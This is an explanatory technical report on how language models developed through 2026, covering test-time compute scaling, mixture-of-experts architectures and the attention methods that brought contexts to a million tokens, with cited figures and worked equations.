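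The 97 percent figure also holds only if the model has the same chance on every task. If it instead solved a fifth of the tasks every time and the others never, 16 attempts would still solve only 20 percent. Real models fall somewhere between. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved problems in one mathematics set 27 percent of the time on average, which would imply 96 percent after ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar reports that the actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps only to a limited extent, because Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems. Adding more judges has a similar limit, because a third of the wrong answers in another test fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

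Voting needs no checker, but it fails when the right answer is in the minority. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 attempts per problem and found many problems for which right answers appeared only rarely. On the mathematics set above, Llama's accuracy with voting stayed near 43 percent, even when its attempts included a right answer for 98 percent of the problems.

### From a research technique to o1

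Snell, Lee and colleagues studied these trade-offs in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), published a month before o1, using competition mathematics problems and a version of Google's PaLM 2. Revising one answer repeatedly tended to suit easier problems, while harder ones could need separate attempts or search. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched the performance of best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation. On problems that the model could sometimes solve, extra computation at answer time could help it outperform a model 14 times larger, with total computation held equal. On the hardest problems, it helped very little, and more pre-training was more effective.

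Those savings don't count the compute Snell and colleagues used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 sampled answers per problem. They also had to fine-tune PaLM 2 to revise its own answers, because simply asking a model to do so didn't work well.

With o1, RLVR made that kind of revision part of the model's ordinary behaviour. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against training computation and one against thinking time. Toby Ord measured their slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 percent. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points, and the second 30 points required ten times as much thinking as the first.

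### What larger budgets bought in 2026

The best measurements since then come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than such tests normally allow. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above its usual range.

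| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

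That is about 12 points on FrontierMath and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam per tenfold increase, well short of o1's 30 on AIME. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, and in half the runs the model received automatic feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Users seldom have a perfect way to check answers, so these gains are closer to an upper limit on what they would get from the same set-up.

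The effect is larger on long tasks, because a small budget cuts them off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete cybersecurity tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate. But METR (2026), which evaluates AI agents, judges that on most tasks agents' returns to extra spending flatten faster than humans'.

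Once gains flatten, a small improvement can add substantially to the price. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings in September. From the lowest setting to the highest, token use rose elevenfold and the score on the firm's index rose from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score by one point and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

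More effort can even lower a model's score. Claude Opus 5 scored lower at its maximum effort setting on two coding tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. The developer of a benchmark that also penalizes unnecessary changes explained that at high effort the model tends to rewrite the surrounding code when a small fix would do.

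The software around a model can matter more than the amount spent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test in which models must work out unfamiliar environments by acting in them. Astra scored 62.7 percent for $26,000 when it could carry forward only its own notes. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 percent for $19,000, at a lower effort setting.

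### Ord's argument that each use will cost more

Ord asked how much of the progress in reasoning models comes from better training and how much from longer answers. In an earlier analysis, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an older Sonnet that was probably its base. The older model scored only slightly below the line plotting the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths. So training made the model a little better at a given length, but most of the improvement came from its new ability to use chains of thought about 30 times as long.

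Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns to reinforcement learning and thinking time. In OpenAI's other o1 chart, a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, a slope half that of the thinking-time line. If multiplying thinking by x adds α log x to the score, and multiplying reinforcement learning by y adds (α/2) log y, the gains are equal when y = x². Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking therefore takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

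Ord checked this rule against later models. A graph from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent as training increased 10,000-fold. With roughly ten times o1's reinforcement learning, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, close to the 1/√10 that the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests, though Ord had to infer that it had received ten times as much of this training as o3.

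Reinforcement learning's low return on computation did not matter while it was a small part of training. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 percent of the computation used for pre-training, total training computation grows by only 9 percent. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought that the leading companies were close to this point. They might get another jump or two beyond GPT-5, but after that most gains would have to come from using more computation for each answer, which would make every answer more expensive.

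### Do the 2026 models bear him out?

The factor of 10,000 rests on little data. Epoch AI objects that it comes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers, and that better algorithms can change the slope. In one smaller experiment, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope at the frontier doubled, Ord's 10,000 would fall to 100. His formula also assumes that both lines keep rising, but a model that has never learned to reason at length can't make good use of a hundred times more tokens.

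Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at a third of the cost. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index falls by a median of 73 times a year, though the estimate varies greatly with the score chosen. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

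*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that an AI system naturally uses more computation on longer jobs, just as a person needs more hours. It suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A higher cost for a longer job is therefore not a sign of worsening returns if the cost of employing a person to do it rises just as fast.

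The 2026 releases support part of Ord's argument. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 used 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20 percent more per task. But at the next-lower setting, it scored 65 at $2.72 per task, while Fable 5's best score was 62 at $3.14. Some of that saving came from Anthropic charging less to reread text its servers had already processed, but Fable 5.1 could also match or beat Fable 5's score without using more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks in all six test sets they compared, and used fewer tokens per solved task in four.

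The best available answer often costs more than the previous best did, as Ord expected, but longer answers account for only part of the improvement, because models also keep getting better at a given length. Outsiders can't tell how much of this comes from reinforcement learning and how much from better pre-training, so the exchange rate remains untested on 2026 models. Ord also allowed for another jump or two, so a year of rapid progress does not prove him wrong.

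### Adoption without a new learning rule

Developers needed little new technology to sell longer reasoning. They added effort settings, and Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* now advises programmers to raise the effort if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests. It recommends a more capable model if the current one had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. Developers already charged by the token, so longer reasoning cost more. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents and one of 100,000 costs $4. The lower price for rereading stored text, 20 cents per million tokens, matters most for agents, which reread their own record at every step.

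Companies mainly needed more capacity to serve users with much longer answers. Ord notes that the leading companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them. They could use their existing accelerators, but needed many more hours on them.

The change spread as fast as RLVR, because the same models introduced both. It is easier to reverse than any change in training, since a user can turn the effort down for the next question without changing the weights, the learning rule or the type of chip. A developer could easily remove long reasoning altogether as a technical matter, but would find it very hard commercially while rivals kept it.

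The change at answer time is partly a result of the change in training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) class gains from inference-time compute as "non-model gains", which do not depend on advances in the base model. That is true when a user raises the effort on one model. But Snell and colleagues had to train PaLM 2 before it could revise its work, and o1 needed reinforcement learning before long chains of thought improved its answers.

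The amount of text a developer expects a model to generate also affects how the model is trained. A developer that expects to generate vast numbers of tokens has a reason to reduce the computation each one takes, even if training then takes more. Ruiloba Portilla compared the size of models, counting only the weights used for each token, with the size that would make the best use of their training computation, and found that models were shrinking relative to that size by about 40 percent a year. Developers were training these smaller models on more text to make up the difference.

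## Why did mixture-of-experts become the default design?

Shrinking a network reduces the computation each token needs, but also reduces how much the network can learn. Developers can't avoid this trade-off in an ordinary, or dense, network because every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) network eases the trade-off by sending each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward units. By the end of 2026, nearly every large model with a published architecture used MoE, an idea that was then 35 years old.

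### How a router divides the work

An MoE model keeps the attention step of the transformer block. It replaces the feed-forward network that follows with many such networks, the experts, and adds a router, which is a small matrix of weights. For each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by its matrix and gets one score per expert.
2. The software selects the K experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
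3. The selected experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted according to the scores.

As *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, writes it, the output is

y = Σ pₑ(x) · FFNₑ(x), summed over the K selected experts,

where FFNₑ is expert e and pₑ is its weight in the sum. Choosing an expert is all or nothing, so backpropagation can't tell the router what a skipped expert would have contributed. The router learns through pₑ instead. If giving a selected expert more weight would have lowered the loss, the gradient raises that expert's score.

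Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them (3.7 percent) for each token, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. At about two operations per active weight, processing a token takes 208 billion FLOPs. A dense model of the same size would take 5.6 trillion, about 27 times as many.

Nearly all of K3's weights are in its experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the dimensions of one layer, in which the router selects 16 of 896 experts. Each expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million weights. Across the 92 layers with experts, that makes 2.72 trillion weights, of which each token uses about 49 billion. The other 55 billion active weights belong to parts that process every token, such as attention and two "shared" experts in each layer. As a result, 3.7 percent of the whole model's weights are active, even though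 the router selects only 1.8 percent of the experts.

MoE saves computation but not memory. The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. At four bits per weight, K3 takes up at least 1.4 terabytes, so just holding it would require ten Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each.

### Keeping every expert in use

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built a language model that ran only a few of its thousands of experts at a time, and in 2021 Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion weights with one expert per token. In theory, these models needed less computation than dense models of the same size, but they were troublesome in practice. Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, citing training stability.

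One problem was that a router, left alone, tends to send most tokens to a small group of experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel et al., 2026) points out that gradients then reach only that group. Those experts improve, which makes the router more likely to pick them, much as early adopters make a technology more attractive in Arthur's theory of increasing returns. The other experts take up memory and learn nothing. Uneven use also wastes time, because the chips that hold rarely used experts have to wait for the busy ones.

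The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training adds to the ordinary prediction loss:

L = L_prediction + α · E · Σ fₑPₑ.

E is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of tokens that went to expert e, and Pₑ is the average probability that the router gave expert e. With four experts and one choice per token, even use makes E · Σ fₑPₑ equal to 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the value is 4. α is hard to choose because it must be large enough for the penalty to have an effect, but not so large that the router learns to spread tokens evenly at the expense of predicting text.

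DeepSeek V3 instead gave each expert a bias bₑ. After each training step, the software raised the bias slightly if the expert had received too few tokens and lowered it if the expert had received too many. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that the router selects the experts with the highest zₑ + bₑ, where zₑ is the raw score, but weights their outputs by a function of zₑ alone. The bias can therefore move tokens to an underused expert without changing how heavily the layer weights that expert's output. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, every expert's load ends up within E − 1 tokens of an even share. DeepSeek still kept a weakened auxiliary loss because, Li and colleagues report, the bias did not work well enough by itself.

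The size of the adjustment step becomes a problem as the number of experts grows. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, says that small steps adapt slowly and large ones make the experts' loads swing back and forth. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a step of 0.001 could harm models with 512 or more experts. Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls routing and optimisation "first-order challenges" at K3's scale.

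Its answer, Quantile Balancing, removes the step. For each token, the software finds the score an expert would have needed to be selected. It then measures how far each expert was above or below that threshold across the whole batch, and sets that expert's bias so that the right number of tokens would have qualified. In Neurohive's small example, four experts with loads of 4, 3, 1 and 0 tokens end up with two each. Each batch of K3's training data is spread over many chips, so the software keeps a histogram of these margins for each expert and adds the histograms together across chips.

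A router that is balanced on average still sends some experts more tokens than others in any one batch. Earlier systems gave each expert a fixed number of slots, commonly twice the number of tokens it would get from an even split. At that size, at least half the slots stayed empty, and a token sent to a full expert could still skip the layer. Software from 2022 lets experts process uneven groups without dropping tokens, and Li and colleagues found that this gave a small but consistent improvement.

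Meta's concern about stability had grounds too. Router scores can grow until training becomes erratic, and in 2022 researchers added a further penalty, the z-loss, to hold them down. In K3 the outputs of the experts themselves began to blow up, because each token passes through almost four matrix multiplications in a row. Moonshot rescaled the numbers before the last of these and replaced the experts' activation function with

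[4 tanh(g/4) · σ(g)] · [25 tanh(u/25)],

where g and u are the results of the expert's two input matrices and σ is the sigmoid function. For small inputs this behaves almost like the usual function, but it can never exceed 4 × 25 = 100. By then developers had shown that very large MoE models could train smoothly. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that its predecessor, with a trillion weights, went through 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike, and credits a new optimiser. Not everyone had such a quiet run: the largest *K2-Horizon* model, also an MoE, had spikes that made its developers go back to earlier checkpoints.

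### Smaller experts and narrower ones

Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023, selects two of eight experts for each token, so there are 28 possible pairs. If each expert were cut into eight pieces and the router selected 16 of the 64, the layer would have the same number of weights and do the same amount of computation per token, but there would be about 490 trillion possible combinations. DeepSeek introduced such fine-grained experts in early 2024, together with a shared expert, which processes every token and is meant to hold what is useful for all of them.

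Developers mostly agree on the first idea but not the second. The 2026 survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* places DeepSeek V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in one main line of designs that differ in their use of shared experts and in load balancing. K3 has two shared experts per layer, while Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026 has none. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding a shared expert never helped and often hurt performance, though their models were far smaller than K3.

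More experts also mean more communication between chips. No chip can hold all the experts of a large model, so developers spread them over many, and in every layer each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimate that for a Qwen3 model with 128 experts on 64 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, moving the tokens takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic when the chips process large batches. But the estimate counts only one matrix multiplication per expert, and these experts have three. Counting all three lowers the ratio to about three, and software can overlap some of the transfers with other work. Even so, communication can easily take longer than the arithmetic that MoE was supposed to reduce.

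When users want fast replies, batches are smaller and reading weights from memory becomes the bottleneck. A chip must read an expert's weights before using them, and the read takes as long for one token as for hundreds. With 8 of 128 experts active per token, each expert processes on average only a sixteenth of the tokens in a batch, so each read serves fewer tokens.

The Nvidia researchers' solution is to shrink the vector that travels. One matrix compresses x from width d to a smaller width ℓ, the experts work at that width, and another matrix expands the result:

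y = W_up · Σ pₑ(x) · FFNₑ(W_down · x) + the output of the shared experts.

This divides both the traffic and the size of each expert by d/ℓ. A developer can keep the saving or use it to add proportionately more experts and send each token to more of them. Kimi K2 sent each token to 8 experts as a vector of 7,168 numbers. K3 halves the vector to 3,584 numbers and doubles the experts per token to 16, so it sends the same number of values per token.

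In January 2026, Elango and colleagues reported that this design consistently gave better accuracy for the same inference cost in training runs with up to 95 billion parameters. Within nine months, three developers were using it at large scale. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super used it in March, K3 in July and Meta's 816-billion-parameter model in October.

Moonshot also had to deal with chips that received too many tokens. Its training software copies popular experts to other chips until every chip has exactly the same number of tokens. Neurohive reports a proof that this is always possible if each chip has room for E/R extra experts, where E is the number of experts and R is the number of chips sharing them. For 896 experts on 64 chips, that is 14 extra experts per chip. Moonshot recommends that users running K3 themselves use at least 64 accelerators with fast connections between them.

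### From Llama 3.1 to near-universal adoption

Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion FLOPs per token, almost four times as many as K3, even though K3 has seven times as many weights. Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, nine months after releasing the 405B model, and ran into other difficulties.

The best record of what followed is Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of published designs. It has 93 entries dated between 27 January and 23 November 2026.

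| Total parameters | MoE | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Above 33 billion | 57 | 0 |
| 33 billion or fewer | 14 | 22 |
| All entries | 71 | 22 |

Raschka chooses which models to include, and several reuse an earlier model's architecture. Three versions of Kimi K2 count separately, for instance, so the 57 large models represent fewer than 57 independent decisions. But they come from over 20 developers in several countries, and none of those developers released a large dense model.

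The gallery leaves out the main models of the closed developers. Google described Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 as sparse MoE models in its technical reports. xAI released the weights of Grok-1, an MoE model that uses two of its eight experts for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025 are MoE, but OpenAI did not say in its published account of GPT-5 whether that model is, and Anthropic did not say whether Claude 4 is. Both companies face the same economics as other developers, so these two models are probably MoE too, but the public evidence does not confirm it.

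As the design spread, the share of weights that each token uses fell sharply and then stopped falling.

| Model | Release | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 | 39 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
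| Mistral's trillion-parameter model | October 2026 | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% |
| Tencent Hy4 | November 2026 | 770 | 49 | 6.4% |

Most of the drop in active share came within eight months in 2024, and large models have mostly stayed between 3 and 7 percent since then. Some developers have kept adding experts while holding computation constant. The Korean model A.X K2 has 256 experts and 688 billion parameters, up from 192 experts and 519 billion parameters in the earlier version, with 33 billion active in both (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Moonshot's K3 selects a smaller fraction of its experts than K2 did, but its active share is higher because it uses three times as many active parameters.

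### What comparisons at equal compute show

The compute budget for the first of those Korean models shows why MoE appeals to developers. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the team had 1,024 H200 GPUs for about 75 days, which it expected to supply 2.55 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 33 billion active parameters on about 12.9 trillion tokens. If the model were dense and used all 519 billion of its parameters for every token, the same compute would cover only about 0.8 trillion tokens.

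This arithmetic matters only if the weights a token skips still improve the model. Li and colleagues tested whether they do in more than 2,000 training runs, comparing MoE and dense models that did the same computation per token. Once the models had 50 million active parameters, even badly configured MoEs often beat the dense ones, and results kept improving as the total grew, up to 128 times as many expert weights as a token used. The dense models won at 10 and 20 million active parameters. The reason seems to be total training compute, because MoEs of those sizes did about as well as the 50-million ones when trained on 20 and 5 times more data, respectively.

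The researchers also split a dense feed-forward network into small weighted pieces that all ran for every token, and it performed worse. So the advantage comes from having more parameters, and dividing up the work only limits the computation they require.

The largest of these models had 6.6 billion parameters in total, and K3 has over 400 times as many. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models, citing work with more than 50 billion parameters in which MoE matched or beat dense models at similar or lower active compute. But *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding of diminishing returns beyond 256 experts. Experts were usually full-sized then and are a fraction of that size today, so a count of 896 now is not equivalent to the same count in 2022.

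Comparing models at equal computation also gives sparse models an advantage, because it ignores memory and communication between chips. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), working at Amazon, fitted a formula for the loss to models with up to 79 billion parameters. For a fixed number of theoretical FLOPs, the formula always predicted the lowest loss for the sparsest model in their range, which had only 1.5 percent of its weights active. They then fixed the hardware and time instead, at four servers of Nvidia B200 GPUs for five days. Sparser models train on less text under this limit because the chips spend more time passing tokens to one another. The best choice was now a less sparse model, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest. Training runs of models with up to 250 billion parameters confirmed that the ranking reverses.

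This may be why the share of weights that are active stopped falling. In theory, a model with 1 percent of its weights active should beat one with 4 percent, and developers have had two years to build one. The best amount of sparsity depends on how fast chips can exchange data, so a change in hardware could raise or lower it.

### Where dense models remain

Li and colleagues' threshold can't explain the 22 dense models in Raschka's gallery, because nearly all of them are far above it. Limited memory is a better explanation. A phone or a single GPU can hold only a limited number of weights, so the useful comparison there is between a dense model and an MoE of the same total size.

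*K2-Horizon* comes close to making that comparison. It compares a dense model of 32 billion parameters with an MoE of 36 billion, about 4.7 billion of them active, both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The dense model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points higher on four standard tests. It also needed about seven times as much computation to train and to run, so the comparison holds data equal but not compute. The MoE also had a new kind of attention, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result is due to the experts. Still, a small lead for the dense model is roughly what one would expect when memory is the limit. The sevenfold saving in computation is reason enough for users with memory to spare to prefer the MoE, and the 14 small MoEs in the gallery suggest that many do.

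Some developers release both dense and MoE models. On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 as a dense model with 31 billion parameters and an MoE with 25 billion, both with the same attention pattern. Two weeks later Alibaba released a 35-billion-parameter MoE in its Qwen3.6 series. Within another week it released a 27-billion-parameter dense version, which keeps the attention design but uses ordinary feed-forward networks instead of experts. Mistral has switched between the two designs over a longer period. It helped make MoE popular with Mixtral, then built its Small series as dense models, and returned to MoE in March 2026 with a version of Small five times the size.

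MoE took about eight years to go from first demonstration, in Shazeer's language model, to general use. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took roughly one year. Most of MoE's eight years went into solving problems of balancing, stability and communication, and a developer starting in 2026 can take the solutions from published papers and code. The developer can even convert a finished dense model into an MoE model, which researchers call upcycling.

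## How did models reach million-token contexts?

Mixture-of-experts reduces the computation in the feed-forward step but doesn't change attention, the part of the block that needs more computation per token as the text gets longer. A model's context is the text it can draw on when it writes the next token, including the user's documents, the conversation so far and the model's own chain of thought. At the start of 2026, most large open-weight models accepted roughly 200,000 to 260,000 tokens. By November most accepted a million, about the length of several long novels. Developers used different methods to reach that length, and the Chinese company MiniMax changed its method twice.

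### The two costs of attention

In an attention layer, each token produces three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the query of token t with the keys of all tokens up to t, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

o_t = Σ a_{t,i} v_i, where a_{t,i} = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d).

Both sums run over the tokens up to t, and d is the length of the vectors. Each layer has many "heads", which do this in parallel with different weights.

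Attention over N tokens needs N(N + 1)/2 comparisons per head, or about half a million for 1,000 tokens and half a trillion for a million. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) puts the computation at 2HdN² FLOPs per layer, where H is the number of heads and d is the dimension of each head. The paper's test model has 41 layers, 64 heads with d = 128, and 6 billion active parameters. At 1,048,576 tokens, attention would average about 700 billion FLOPs per token, while multiplying by the weights takes about 12 billion. The two are equal at around 18,000 tokens, so in a short conversation attention would take less computation than the weights.

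The other cost is memory. To write a new token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B has 64 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. Counting both keys and values, that makes

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB, per token.

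Granite accepts at most 131,072 tokens. At 1,048,576 tokens, its cache for a single conversation would take 256 GiB, nearly all the memory of two Nvidia H200 chips. The chips would also have to read the whole cache for every new token, which would take almost 30 milliseconds. Serving more users at once wouldn't reduce the amount of cache read per token, because each conversation has its own cache.

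Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, stores 12 KiB per token, according to the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, so a million tokens take 12 GiB. It has 12 attention layers, compared with Granite's 64, and each stores a quarter as much as one of Granite's.

### Storing less for each token

In the original transformer, every query head had its own keys and values. Granite has 32 query heads, so that design would need 1 MiB of memory per token. Grouped-query attention (GQA), which Google researchers published in 2023, lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Granite four heads share a set, and in Lai and colleagues' test model 16 do.

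DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the keys and values. The layer multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get a much shorter vector c = W_down · x, and stores only c. Other matrices can recover the keys and values of every head from it. The software doesn't even have to rebuild the keys, because

q · (W_K c) = (W_Kᵀ q) · c,

so it can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. An MLA layer in Kimi K3 stores 1,152 bytes per token, against 4,096 for a layer of Granite.

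DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, also compresses its cache along the length of the text, so that several neighbouring tokens share an entry. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes only 9.6 KiB per token across 61 layers.

### Reading only part of the text

A sliding window limits attention to the most recent tokens. In a history of sparse attention, Zhang credits Mistral with pioneering the method in open models, using a window of 4,096 tokens. Windows have since become much narrower. In Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, 39 layers have a window of 128 tokens, and nine "global" layers cover the whole context.

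The gallery lists MiMo-V2.5's cache at 217.5 KiB per token, almost as much as Granite's, but 195 KiB of that is for the windowed layers, which discard entries once they fall outside the window. At a million tokens, those 39 layers hold about 24 MiB, while the nine global layers hold 22.5 GiB. Information can travel further than one window by moving up to 128 tokens in each windowed layer, but 39 layers cover only about 5,000 tokens, so anything earlier can reach the new token only through the global layers.

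A window has the same shape whatever the text contains. Sparse selection instead chooses which tokens to read for each query. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, a layer works like this:

1. A small network called the indexer gives every earlier token a score, using shorter and cheaper comparisons than attention itself.
2. The software keeps the tokens with the highest scores, typically 2,048.
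3. The layer runs ordinary attention over those tokens only.

As with the router in an MoE layer, selection is all or nothing, so the prediction loss can't train the indexer directly. Lai and colleagues, who work mostly at MiniMax, train theirs to imitate the attention layer, using a second loss that measures how far the indexer's distribution over the selected tokens differs from the real attention weights. The gradient of this loss changes only the indexer. During a short warm-up period, the layer still attends to all tokens, so the indexer can learn before its selections affect the layer's output.

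MiniMax's version selects 16 blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens, because a chip reads contiguous memory faster than scattered entries. At a million tokens, it cuts attention computation by a factor of 28.4. On Nvidia H800 chips, the measured speed-up over GQA was 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for writing new tokens. These speed-ups are smaller than the reduction in computation because selecting blocks and gathering the queries that need them takes extra work.

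Attention computation still grows quadratically with context length, because the indexer scores every earlier token for each new one. In MiniMax's design, this scoring makes up nearly nine-tenths of the remaining attention computation at a million tokens. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 does less scoring by reusing one indexer's choice of tokens in the next three layers. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the cache as a tree of summaries, so the number of comparisons per query grows logarithmically with context length. At 524,000 tokens on one H200, this made reading 3.2 times faster and writing 3.8 times faster than full attention.

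Sparse selection also saves no storage. Any token might be useful to a later query, so the software has to keep them all.

### A memory of fixed size

A different family of methods does away with the growing cache. In its simplest form, linear attention, each head keeps a matrix S, adds every new token to it, and reads from it with the query:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, and o_t = S_tᵀ q_t.

The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, and every token takes the same amount of computation. But entries interfere with each other. Suppose a text gives a price as 10 and later corrects it to 4, and the model stores both under the same key, a vector of length 1. When the model looks up the price, the matrix returns 14, the sum of the two prices, instead of 4.

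DeltaNet fixes this by adding only the difference between the new value and what S already returns for that key:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t)ᵀ.

With β = 1, S now returns 4. As codepointer points out in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, this update is a step of gradient descent that the layer performs on its own memory while it reads.

Gated DeltaNet first multiplies the old matrix by a number α between 0 and 1, so that old entries fade. If α is 0.99, about 37 percent of an entry remains after 100 tokens. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) uses 128 such numbers instead of one, one for each row of the matrix, so part of the memory can fade quickly while another part lasts. Mamba-2, which Nvidia's Nemotron models use, came from research on state-space models, but it also keeps a fading memory of fixed size.

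### Why hybrids keep some attention over the whole context

In K3, S is a 128-by-128 matrix, so it can hold at most 128 values without interference between their keys. A model has many such matrices, but it still can't keep a million tokens as separate entries. Raschka describes the result as a compressed summary of the past. What the layer keeps is determined before the later text shows which details are needed, whereas an attention layer can go back to a particular name or line of code.

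Developers therefore combine the two in hybrids, in which most layers have a fixed memory and the rest use attention over the whole context. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's October 2025 paper, provides the best controlled evidence for this approach. It compared models trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid, with 20 fixed-memory layers (KDA) and 7 full-attention layers (MLA), scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tests. The full-attention version scored lower and wrote long outputs more slowly.

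Nobody has settled how many attention layers a hybrid needs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three fixed-memory layers for each attention layer, and K3 has nearly the same ratio, at 69 to 24. Nemotron 3 Ultra's ratio is four to one. The Ling 3.0 series went from five to one in its 124-billion-parameter model to seven to one in its 560-billion-parameter model. Raschka warns that these models also differ in their data, experts and software, so their overall results can't show which ratio is best. The range suggests that developers can build good models without finding the best ratio.

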